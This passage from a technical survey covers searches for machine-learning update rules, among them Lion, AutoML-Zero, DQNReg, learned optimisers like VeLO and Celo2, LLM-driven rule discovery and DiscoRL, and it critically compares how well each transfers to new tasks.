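The rule multiplies the gradient by 2.72 if the signs agree and by 0.37 otherwise. A second rule, AddSign, replaces the exponential with $1 + \text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)$, which doubles the gradient when the signs agree and sets it to zero when they don't.

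Both rules transferred to tasks that the search had not used. They improved a small ImageNet classifier by up to 0.4 percentage points and an English-to-German translation system by up to 0.7 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality. But when Chen and colleagues trained two vision transformers on ImageNet, tuning the learning rate and weight penalty of each rule, both did worse than AdamW. PowerSign reached 77.4% and 79.0%, AddSign 77.4% and 78.5%, and AdamW 78.9% and 80.1%. Chen and colleagues think the search space was too narrow. It supplied predefined running averages, so the controller could not change how a rule accumulates past gradients, and Lion's advantage depends on accumulating them differently.

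### Evolving the network and its rule together

Neural Optimizer Search assumed a given network and correct gradients. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, assumed neither. In their search, a candidate is a program with three functions:

- **Setup** runs once and can set starting values, such as random weights.
- **Predict** receives an input and computes an output.
- **Learn** runs after each training example, receives the correct answer, and can change anything in memory.

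The population starts with empty programs. Each line applies one of 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector or drawing a random number. The list contains no derivatives, so a program that uses gradients has to compute them itself. The structure, starting weights and update rule evolve together under aging evolution. A mutation inserts or removes a line, changes one argument, or fills a whole function with random lines.

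Good programs are rare in this space. Even after Real and colleagues fixed the length of the programs and allowed only the operations needed, one random program in ten million learned a simple linear relationship as well as a standard method. Evolution found such programs about five times as often, and its lead grew on harder problems. In architecture search, by contrast, random search often does nearly as well as evolution.

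The search could test up to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, because the tasks were tiny and the system recognised duplicates. It ran each new program for ten training steps and ten validation steps, and if the predictions matched those of an earlier program, it reused that program's score.

Real and colleagues tested whether evolution could find both a neural network and its training method, using data generated by a "teacher", a small two-layer network with random weights. With a single teacher, evolution copied the teacher's weights into the evolved program. With 100 teachers that had different weights, no fixed set of weights could work, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer. However, the search allowed only the operations that such networks need, so evolution did not discover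 the method from nothing.

The evolved version of backpropagation is slightly wrong. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, both weights equal to 1, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3. The neuron outputs 2, so the prediction is 2 and the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises both weights by 0.2. The evolved program raises the first by 0.2 but the second by only 0.1, because its update to the second weight depends on whether the neuron is active, not on how large its output is.

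A larger search used 10,000 processes for five days and nearly all the operations. Its tasks were to tell apart two classes of small images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and the researchers used separate pairs of classes to choose among the results. The best program adds noise to its input, multiplies two versions of the input together through a weight matrix, scales each gradient to length one, and makes predictions with the sum of all its past weights. Real and colleagues tuned its constants and gave two hand-designed baselines as much computation as the discovery and tuning had used. The table shows accuracy on two-class tasks:

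| Dataset | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced images | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The gain held on three datasets that the search had not used and against well-tuned baselines. But the evolved program differs from the baselines in both structure and update rule, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The baselines were also only simple networks, because the search space could not express convolution or batch normalisation.

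Evolution also fitted the learning procedure to the conditions of the search. When a program had ten epochs to learn from 800 examples, a falling learning rate evolved in 30 out of 30 runs. With 100 epochs, it evolved in three out of 30. Some programs fitted the search tasks by accident, for instance by multiplying two stored values whose product happened to be a suitable learning rate. Such coincidences fail on other data, so Real and colleagues had to find these lines by hand and replace them with a tunable constant.

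### Evolving a loss for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. Nobody supplies correct answers, so the choice of loss is a large part of the learning procedure. One standard method, DQN, trains a network $Q$ to predict the total future reward of taking an action $a$ in a situation $s$. Its loss is $\delta^2$, where

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big)$$

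Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count a little less, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the network. Minimising this loss moves each prediction towards the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step. This method is called temporal-difference learning.

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, evolved the loss and used Adam to update the weights. They wrote each loss as a graph of up to 20 operations and labelled every value with a type, such as state, action or number, so that the same loss could run in any environment. The only mutation replaced one node with a random operation with random inputs. They scored each loss by the average reward over all of training, which favoured losses that helped agents learn quickly. They tried a loss on harder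 tasks only if it first did well at balancing a pole on a cart. A search evaluated about 20,000 losses in three days on 300 processors.

The choice of training tasks affected what the search found. Starting from random graphs and using only the pole task, evolution found the DQN loss without the discount. When the researchers added a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the search found the complete DQN loss.

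Searches that started from DQN found new losses, the simplest of which is DQNReg:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\, Q(s,a)$$

The extra term lowers the predictions. If the network fits exactly, the loss is lowest at $\delta = -0.05$, so each prediction ends up 0.05 below its target. This has the same effect as subtracting 0.05 from every reward, and with a discount of 0.99 the shortfall can add up to 5 over a long task. Lower predictions can help because DQN tends to overestimate, since taking the maximum favours actions whose value the network happens to overestimate. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true values, while DQN's were often above them.

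The DQNReg loss transferred well beyond the three small grid worlds used in the search. It matched or beat DQN and a standard variant on nearly all the other grid worlds and control tasks. It also had the highest score on all four Atari games in the comparison, for example 65,516 on Road Runner against 44,127 for the best baseline. The evidence that it beats tuned baselines is weaker, because Co-Reyes and colleagues took the Atari baselines from other papers, whose code and training may have differed, and on the simpler tasks they gave every method the same settings instead of tuning each one.

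### Lion

Chen and colleagues looked for a rule that could compete with AdamW on large networks. They filled the first population with 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a short program. The available functions were 45 common mathematical ones, including the sign, and a program could store as much information per weight as AdamW does. A mutation could insert a line, delete one or change an argument, which includes multiplying a constant by a random factor. The search went as follows:

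1. Aging evolution mutates the better of two randomly drawn programs.
2. A check that takes almost no time traces how the new program's output depends on its inputs. This catches errors and programs equivalent to earlier ones.
3. A program that passes trains a small network for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and its validation result is the score.
4. When progress stops, a new search starts from the best program found so far.
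5. The most promising programs go on to tasks that are ten times larger, and those that beat the baseline there go on to tasks 100 times larger.

One search generated between 200,000 and 300,000 programs but had to train networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because about 89% were equivalent to earlier ones. The repeated searches took about 3,000 chip-days in total. Random search did much worse than evolution, and the best of its more than two million programs was still clearly inferior to AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that could change only the constants in AdamW, even though that search had four times as much computation.

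The larger tasks in step 5 were necessary because of meta-overfitting, in which scores on the small task keep rising while performance on a larger task falls. In about half of 50 searches, this began early, as measured on a task 500 times larger than the small one. Searches in which it began later found programs that worked better on the larger task.

The winning program was untidy. It included an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine whose result nothing used, and a division of $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$, which is the same as taking the sign. Chen and colleagues simplified it by hand to the following rule, in which $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight penalty:

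$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(0.9m + 0.1g) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99m + 0.01g$$

The evolved constants work out at about 0.997 in place of 0.99, so the people who simplified the rule also altered it slightly.

Lion mixes old and new gradients in one proportion to compute the step and in another to update its stored average. Suppose the stored average is 0.02 and a large gradient of −0.3 arrives. The mixture for the step is −0.012, so the weight immediately changes direction. The stored average falls only to 0.017, so one unusual batch does not erase the longer history. A plain sign rule has a single average, so it must either respond slowly to new gradients or lose the older history quickly.

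Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight penalty for both Lion and AdamW and trained the same networks for the same number of steps. The results on ImageNet were:

| Network and training | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Vision transformer, light data augmentation | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Vision transformer, strong data augmentation | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| The same, with batches of 32,000 images | 75.4% | 77.9% |

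Lion also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one number per weight instead of two. It did better than AdamW or a similar rule at training image generators and mid-sized language models, none of which closely resemble the small search tasks. However, it made no difference to how well language models of up to 7.5 billion weights predicted text after training on a very large dataset, although the models trained with Lion scored slightly better on some later tests. Chen and colleagues also expect no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples.

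Lion comes closest of these rules to showing that a search can find a better learning procedure. Its gains extend to much larger tasks, in comparisons that use the same networks and tuned baselines. But all these comparisons come from the team that developed Lion, and the gains range from about two points to nothing. People also contributed a good deal, including AdamW as a starting point, the list of functions and the final simplification. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that Google uses Lion in its model for predicting ad clicks. It also reports that the abrupt sign can prevent some models from converging, and describes a variant, RLion, that replaces the sign with a smooth curve.

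*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) describes a much smaller search and shows that such gains can easily come from the set-up. The search evolved combinations of seven ready-made terms for 13 hours on one graphics processor. The best rule adds a sign term to an Adam term and scored an average of 0.895 on three small image datasets, compared with 0.872 for Adam. The search used these same datasets, and the score was based on test accuracy. The search also chose a warmup and a falling learning rate, so some of the gain may come from the schedule. Marfinetz sees the sign term as independent support for Lion, but it was one of the seven terms the search could choose from.

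### When language models write the rules

In 2026, several groups used language models to propose changes to the update rule. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit working code for the standard reinforcement learning methods DQN, PPO and SAC. The model can change five parts of the code, including the loss for predictions and the bonus for exploring.

A search first changes one part at a time, favouring parts where changes have recently helped and parts it has seldom tried. It then combines the best versions and lets the model change several parts together. Candidates first train for 50,000 steps with one random start. The better ones train for 200,000 steps with two random starts, and the best five train for a million steps with three. Testing 230 programs this way took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 to train them all fully.

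The evolved code beat the original on all 26 combinations of task and method, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. However, these are gains over the researchers' own basic code. When they started again from strong open-source versions of SAC, the median gain over nine tasks was only 2.6%. The table shows the average reward for three simulated running robots:

| Task | Own code | After evolution | Open-source code | After evolution |
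|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |

On these three tasks and one other of the nine, the code evolved from the basic version scored lower than the unevolved open-source version. Much of the headline gain therefore came from repairing a weak starting point. The gains on Ant and Cheetah are more substantial, but the searches used the same task for scoring and for the final comparison, and the last round of three runs was also used to pick the winner. Averages over three runs can be very unreliable. On one robot-arm task, where the average rose to 141 times the baseline, the three runs scored 3, 4 and 2,887.

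The results are more interesting for the ideas that recur across searches. In 16 of the 17 SAC searches and all five PPO searches, the winning program used a loss that reduces the influence of very large errors. Li and colleagues also report that selected programs transfer to tasks not used in the search.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to force the search away from familiar methods by prohibiting the temporal-difference error and other standard parts of reinforcement learning. They built on REvolve, a system that evolves reward functions. The language model either rewrites one component of a rule or combines two rules, preferably good ones whose code differs. Scoring one candidate rule takes 25 training runs, five random starts in each of five environments.

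The best rule learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the agent to imitate the plans. Sygkounas and colleagues tested the rule on the five search environments and five new ones. The table shows the highest average reward during training on one search environment and four new ones. All three methods reached the maximum on the fifth new one.

| Environment | PPO | SAC | Evolved rule |
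|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (used in the search) | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 |
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 |

The rule works on new environments, but it clearly beats both standard methods only on Swimmer. The researchers also tuned its internal constants separately for every environment, including the new ones, which helped it. Performance often fell later in training, which a table of best results does not show. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules recombine known mechanisms and do not introduce fundamentally new ones.

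*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returned to rules for training transformers. Chen and colleagues' list of functions lacked the matrix operations that more elaborate rules need. OPTScientist provides them in a small special-purpose language, and a compiler rejects invalid rules before training, such as those that apply a matrix operation to a list. Language models in four separate roles propose hypotheses, write the rules, compile and test them, and review the results. If the search keeps failing in ways that suggest the language is too limited, the reviewer can add a small new building block to it.

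The resulting rule, RS-MR, builds on Muon's idea of treating the gradients of a weight matrix as a whole and evening out the strength of their different directions. RS-MR also normalises each row and reduces the updates for some blocks of the matrix. It trains only the weight matrices inside the transformer, and AdamW trains everything else. Li and colleagues report that RS-MR consistently beats Muon and uses only slightly more memory. They compared the two on their own pretraining benchmark, on the kind of task the search was optimising, so the comparison does not show whether the advantage would extend to other kinds of network or to a version of Muon tuned by someone else.

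### Generating the tasks

Most of these searches used only a handful of tasks, because people had to build each one. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates tasks automatically. A short configuration file sets the area of machine learning, the parts of the learning program that an agent may change, the datasets it may use, and the datasets hidden from it until it finishes. For example, a task might let the agent change the loss and the network of a reinforcement learning program but not its update rule. Before the final test, DiscoGen overwrites any changes to files the agent was not allowed to edit.

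The number of possible tasks in one area is

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The 2 stands for two starting points (an empty file or a working baseline) and the 3 for three goals (accuracy, speed or energy use). There are $b$ versions of the code, $m$ parts that the agent may be allowed to change, and $d$ datasets. The last bracket counts the ways to split the datasets into known, hidden and unused, with at least one known and one hidden. Two versions, six parts and four datasets give 6 × 2 × 63 × 50 = 37,800 tasks, and DiscoGen as a whole includes billions.

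A setup like this can separate a better rule from a better network by fixing one and allowing changes to the other. It also tests transfer directly. Goldie and colleagues found that algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones the agent had worked with, which earlier benchmarks could miss because they tested on familiar datasets. In another experiment, they tuned an agent's instructions on randomly generated tasks. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning.

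## Can an update rule be learned by gradient descent, and does it work on new tasks?

An update rule can be a small neural network that takes inputs such as the gradient and its running averages and outputs the change to each weight. Mutation changes a formula like Lion in discrete steps, but a network's weights can change by tiny amounts, so an outer loop can train the rule by gradient descent, much as DARTS trains its architecture parameters. These rules have done very well on the tasks they were trained on. Results on new tasks are mixed, though they improved a good deal in 2025 and 2026.

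### Differentiating through a training run

The gradient that improves the rule is the meta-gradient. One round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Start a network from random weights on some task.
2. Update its weights $T$ times with the current rule. Researchers call this unrolling the rule.
3. Measure the loss of the resulting network.
4. Work backwards through all $T$ updates to find how that loss would change if each weight of the rule changed slightly.
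5. Adjust the rule's weights and start again, usually on another task.

If $p$ stands for the rule's weights and $w_t$ for the network's weights after update $t$, the fourth step computes

$$\frac{dL(w_T)}{dp} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial w_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial p}$$

The sum has one term per update because the rule acts at every update. The factor on the right is the direct effect of the rule on update $t$, and the product carries that effect forward through the later updates. DARTS unrolls only one training step, so its gradient has no such product.

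The product causes most of the trouble. Suppose the rule is a single number, the step size $p$, and the network has one weight with the loss $w^2/2$. Each update multiplies the weight by $1-p$. Starting from $w = 1$, the meta-gradient after $T$ updates is $-T(1-p)^{2T-1}$:

| Step size | 1 update | 10 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.35 | −0.00000008 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 22,168 | about $10^{37}$ |

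The meta-gradient has the right sign in both cases, since 0.1 is too small and 2.5 is too large. But over 100 updates it either almost disappears or explodes, so its size is no guide to how far the outer loop should move. Working backwards also requires the intermediate values of every update, so the program has to keep them all in memory or compute them again.

### Cutting the unroll short

The usual remedy is to differentiate through only a few updates at a time. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this prevents exploding and vanishing gradients but biases the result. The rule is trained to make progress within the short window, which does not always lead to good final performance.

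Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 1, and the loss is $(w_1^2 + 10w_2^2)/2$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.10 brings the second weight to zero in one step but moves the first slowly. With a step size of 0.18, the second weight jumps back and forth across zero for a while.

| Step size | Loss at the start | After 1 update | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.41 | 0.0074 |
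| 0.18 | 5.5 | 3.54 | 0.0008 |

From this starting point, an outer loop that evaluated step sizes over ten or fewer updates would select 0.10. The larger step size gives a lower loss from the eleventh update onward, and after 20 updates its loss is about one-ninth of the loss with 0.10.

Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass. The program adds a random change to the rule's weights, trains a network with the altered rule, trains another with the opposite change, and compares the two final losses. Write each change as $\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers of typical size 1 and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Averaging over $n$ such changes gives an estimate of the meta-gradient:

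$$\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(p+\sigma\epsilon_i) - L(p-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]$$

The method needs little memory, and the averaging makes exploding gradients less of a problem, but each comparison takes two complete training runs. A newer version, persistent evolution strategies, adjusts the rule after every short segment of a run. It keeps a running total of the random changes, which removes the bias caused by splitting the run into segments.

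### Learned optimisers

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) traces the current approach to Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, who in 2016 used a recurrent network as the update rule. The same small network updates each weight separately, so it can train networks of any size. For several years, such rules worked mainly on small problems.

The largest attempt to go further is VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained for about 4,000 TPU-months on a wide range of tasks, including training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. They used evolution strategies and scored each complete training run by its final training loss. In VeLO, a recurrent network runs once for each weight matrix and generates the weights of a tiny network, which then runs on each entry of that matrix.

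VeLO, without any tuning, needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks tested. On about half, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 tuned settings of a stronger version of Adam on more than 85% of the tasks. It had learned to warm up and then reduce its step size without a programmed schedule.

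These tasks were similar to the ones in its training. Metz and colleagues also report where VeLO failed:

- Above about 500 million weights it fell behind tuned baselines, and it was unstable on a language model with 8 billion.
- It got worse as training runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its own training.
- When they continued a finished run, the loss often jumped or slowly diverged.
- It trained a simulated walking robot less well than Adam with default settings.

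Rezk and colleagues then tested VeLO on four tasks from AlgoPerf. VeLO must be given the number of steps in a run in advance, and its results depended on that number. With the full step count, VeLO reached the training target in time on a graph-network task but not on a recommendation task, and with three quarters of the count the results were reversed. Neither setting reached the target on ImageNet or on reconstructing medical scans. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss of six rules on one of the four tasks. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. The other rules ran with default settings, so tuning gave them no advantage over VeLO.

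More recent learned optimisers do better with far less computing. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) trained an update rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of 8×8-pixel images. The rule then beat both VeLO and AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any network in the rule's own training. It also stayed stable for 50,000 steps on a vision transformer, although it had never trained on runs longer than 2,000 steps.

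Celo2 achieves this partly by learning less than VeLO, which learned its own step sizes. Celo2 learns only the direction of the update, which it always rescales to a standard size, and people choose the learning rate and schedule. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 and for AdamW. They also added Muon's existing method for evening out the directions of a matrix update, and used Adam for weights that are not in matrices. Both improved the results, so the learned network accounts for only some of the advantage.

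*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bias towards short unrolls. Unrolls normally start from random weights, so short ones train the rule only on the beginning of training. The method saves the network at the point of lowest loss, just before progress stopped or reversed, and often starts the next unroll there. Early on, the rule also learns to imitate AdamW or Muon, because an untrained rule performs so badly in these later stages that its meta-gradients are mostly noise.

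Applying this to the Celo2 design took less than seven GPU-hours. The resulting rule beat tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million weights, but Muon was still the best on a model with 1.3 billion weights.

Learning an update rule can now take less computing than tuning a standard one. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports 0.87 GPU-hours for training its rule, compared with 7.52 for trying 17 settings of AdamW on a single vision transformer.

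### A reinforcement learning rule from toy worlds

DQN and other standard reinforcement learning methods fix in advance what the agent predicts, usually its future reward. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether what an agent should predict could be learned as part of the update rule.

In Learned Policy Gradient, the agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a prediction made of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. The update rule is a recurrent network that processes a short stretch of the agent's experience backwards. For each step, it outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action and what the 30 numbers should have been. Its inputs are the reward, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions. The rule never receives the image or the identity of the action,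 so it can train agents in any environment.

Oh and colleagues trained the rule on 960 agents at once, in 15 toy environments. Most were small grids with objects to collect, and the rest were chains of states in which the first action decides a reward at the end. Because memory was limited, they differentiated through only five updates at a time, though each agent made roughly 800 to 23,000 updates in its lifetime. Training took about a day on a 16-core TPU.

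The rule did better than A2C, a standard hand-written method, in most of the toy environments. A version restricted to ordinary reward predictions did much worse, so leaving the meaning of the 30 numbers open helped. The researchers found that these numbers encoded expected future reward over several time horizons at once. Training had also produced a form of temporal-difference learning, in which later predictions help set the targets for earlier ones.

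They then used the same rule to train agents on 57 Atari games. The agents outscored humans on 14, which is surprising for a rule learned only in toy environments, but overall the rule did worse than A2C. The researchers had also chosen the version of the rule and its settings by their results on Breakout and Boxing, two of the 57 games, so the test was not completely independent. The agents outscored humans on more games as the researchers added more kinds of toy environment to the rule's training.

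### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, took the same idea much further. It replaced the toy problems with complex games and trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all with the same rule. The rule is again a network, called the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so its instructions are useless at first.

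The meta-network sets targets, and the agent learns by moving its outputs towards them. According to a detailed summary of the study, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the agent has five outputs: 

- the probabilities of its actions;
- a set of predictions about the current situation, with no fixed meaning;
- a set of predictions about each possible action, also with no fixed meaning;
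- the expected future reward of each action;
- a prediction of its own later action probabilities.

The meta-network sets the targets for the first three. People chose the meanings of the last two. The agent's loss is the sum of the distances between its outputs and their targets.

Suppose an agent gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the meta-network sets a target of 0.7. One update might move the probability to 0.55. If agents that make such moves go on to earn more reward, the meta-gradient changes the meta-network so that it sets higher targets in similar circumstances. In symbols, with $J$ for the reward that the updated agent earns,

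$$\nabla_p J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_p w \cdot \nabla_w J(w)\big]$$

To improve the shared rule, the program multiplies two factors for each agent and averages the products over all the agents. The first factor is how the agent's weights depend on the meta-network, which the program computes by working backwards through a window of updates. The second is how the agent's reward depends on its weights.

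The first version, Disco57, came from 128 agents playing 57 Atari games. It took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores. The best rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, or about as many as in three ordinary full-length experiments. The second version, Disco103, added 16 ProcGen games, whose levels a program generates, and the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, set in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. It used 206 agents and took 60 hours on 2,048 cores.

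On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86, higher than any earlier published rule. Researchers normally scale Atari scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. Disco57 had trained on these games, so the score shows how well a rule can fit a set of tasks, not how well it transfers. The other benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game with a huge number of possible situations, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

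| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | trained on it; best published score | trained on it; about the same |
| ProcGen | new; beat published methods | trained on it; better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | new | trained on it; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | new; competitive | new; human level |
| NetHack | new; third place in a 2021 contest | new; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | new | new; close to MuZero |

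Disco103's gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are expected, since it was trained on them. Its gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are more interesting because neither rule had been trained on these. Training on a wider range of environments seems to produce a rule that transfers better, but the larger run also used more computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety alone.

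The comparisons with published methods isolate the rule's effect less well. MuZero, for example, plans ahead with a learned model of the game, so it differs from a DiscoRL agent in much more than how it learns.

Oh and colleagues also examined the predictions that had no assigned meaning. These often rise shortly before important events, such as large rewards, and they carry information about how varied the agent's actions will soon be. The action probabilities and reward predictions did not capture this information, so the meta-network appears to have learned something new.

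People still designed much of DiscoRL. According to the *Paper Notes*, they chose the agents' architecture, the two predictions with fixed meanings, how to measure distance from a target, and the meta-training procedure. They also chose the form of the meta-network, a recurrent network that processes a short stretch of an agent's experience backwards, and left only its weights to meta-training. The strongest evidence for DiscoRL comes from games with a short list of possible actions, not from tasks such as controlling a robot's joints.

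### Disco103 in other researchers' experiments

Google DeepMind released Disco103, and other researchers have tried it in conditions far from those of its training. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents for four million steps on six games. Four of these are Atari games that Disco103 had trained on, but here the agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. The table shows the average score of five agents:

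| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a method from the 2010s, is ahead on four of the six games, and the difference on Seaquest is well within the variation between agents. This result is little evidence of how Disco103 performs with large agents and long training, the conditions it was designed for, but it suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on them.

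In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) studied a memory inside Disco103 that carries information from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game with a falling ball, Luo multiplied all the rewards by factors between 0.001 and 1,000. Disco103 reached at least 80% of the best possible score over the whole range. When Luo reset the memory after every update, it reached that level only for factors of 1 and above. So the rule adapts to the size of the rewards, which is useful in a new environment.

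Luo also reversed the effect of the actions during training, and Disco103 recovered much better than DQN. This was partly because the two methods learned from stores of past experience that differed in size. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly better.

Disco103 learned from agents that acted alone. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested it in settings where a partner learns at the same time, so the environment keeps changing. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams of agents.

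In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training with Disco103. When Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with the pre-training version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start. The agent had not become better at the task in general, and the team's gain came from changes in the partner and the way the two had adapted to each other. With eight times as much training, agents trained with Disco103 overtook those trained with MAPPO, both with their own partners and with unfamiliar ones.

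In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, teams trained with MAPPO scored 18.5. When Luo and Li replaced the partner with an unfamiliar one, MAPPO agents scored 3.0, while agents trained with Disco103, an update rule from single-agent games, scored 10.0. The MAPPO agents had settled into fixed habits and got in the new partner's way in 28% of cases, compared with 13% for Disco103. The two methods also differ in network size and in how they store experience, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, Disco103 was usable with partners and, in this game, more flexible than the standard method.

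### Evolved, distilled or written by a language model

It is not yet clear whether a neural network is the best form for a learned rule. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of producing a learned rule. They first trained a neural network by evolution strategies, or by meta-gradients in the case of Learned Policy Gradient. They then fitted three other rules to imitate it (distillation): a network of the same size, a network with layers half as wide, and a short formula. Separately, they had OpenAI's language model o3-mini write rules as code, starting from a standard hand-written rule and using the scores of its earlier attempts.

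Researchers used these methods to learn update rules for several parts of a reinforcement learning program. They trained most of the rules on either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or a set of simplified Atari games. They trained Learned Policy Gradient on small grid worlds. They then tested the rules on environments outside the training set.

| Learned part | Quantities it uses | Best in training environments | Best in new environments |
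|---|---|---|---|
| Term in PPO's loss that limits each change | 7 | neural network and its copies | language model |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | language model | language model |
| OPEN, an optimiser with extra inputs such as inactive neurons | 12 | neural network or same-size copy | neural network or same-size copy |
| OPEN with a memory | 12 | neural network | language model |

The language model's rules often transferred best, mostly because they stayed close to their starting point. Its version of OPEN with a memory is almost the same as Adam, which already works nearly everywhere. The model also needed only tens of candidates, while an evolutionary search tests thousands. It failed badly when it had many unfamiliar inputs and a weaker starting rule.

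The comparison favours the language model in one respect, because the researchers tuned its rules' learning rate separately for every environment, including the new ones. They also trained each rule only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The same-size copies sometimes transferred slightly better than the original network and required no new experience. Turning a network into a formula rarely helped, although Chen and colleagues had argued that formulas should transfer better.

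### Why transfer is the hard part

Rezk and colleagues point out that training an update rule already produces good solutions to the training tasks, so the rule must work on new tasks to justify the computation. Yet the outer loop optimizes performance only on the training tasks.

Widening the set of training tasks is difficult. Metz and colleagues note that researchers can collect images and text from the internet, but no similar supply of tasks exists. Each example for the outer loop is also a whole training run. Researchers therefore use small networks and short runs, and the learned rule must then work on much larger networks and much longer runs.

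Small errors compound over a long run. If a rule makes the weights 0.1% too large at every update, they are about seven times too large after 2,000 updates, which might affect the outer loop's objective only slightly. After 50,000 updates they are more than $10^{21}$ times too large. Something similar happened to VeLO on a language model with 100 million weights, when the values inside the network grew until the computer could no longer represent them accurately. The researchers fixed this by adding a standard weight penalty by hand.

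A rule can also come to depend on features that all its training tasks happen to share, such as the length of a run, the size of the rewards or the best step size. A flexible rule has more ways to do this. Celo2 addresses this problem by fixing the size of the step and leaving less to learn, which gives up possible gains. DiscoRL addresses it by training on many more environments, which requires a supply of good ones.

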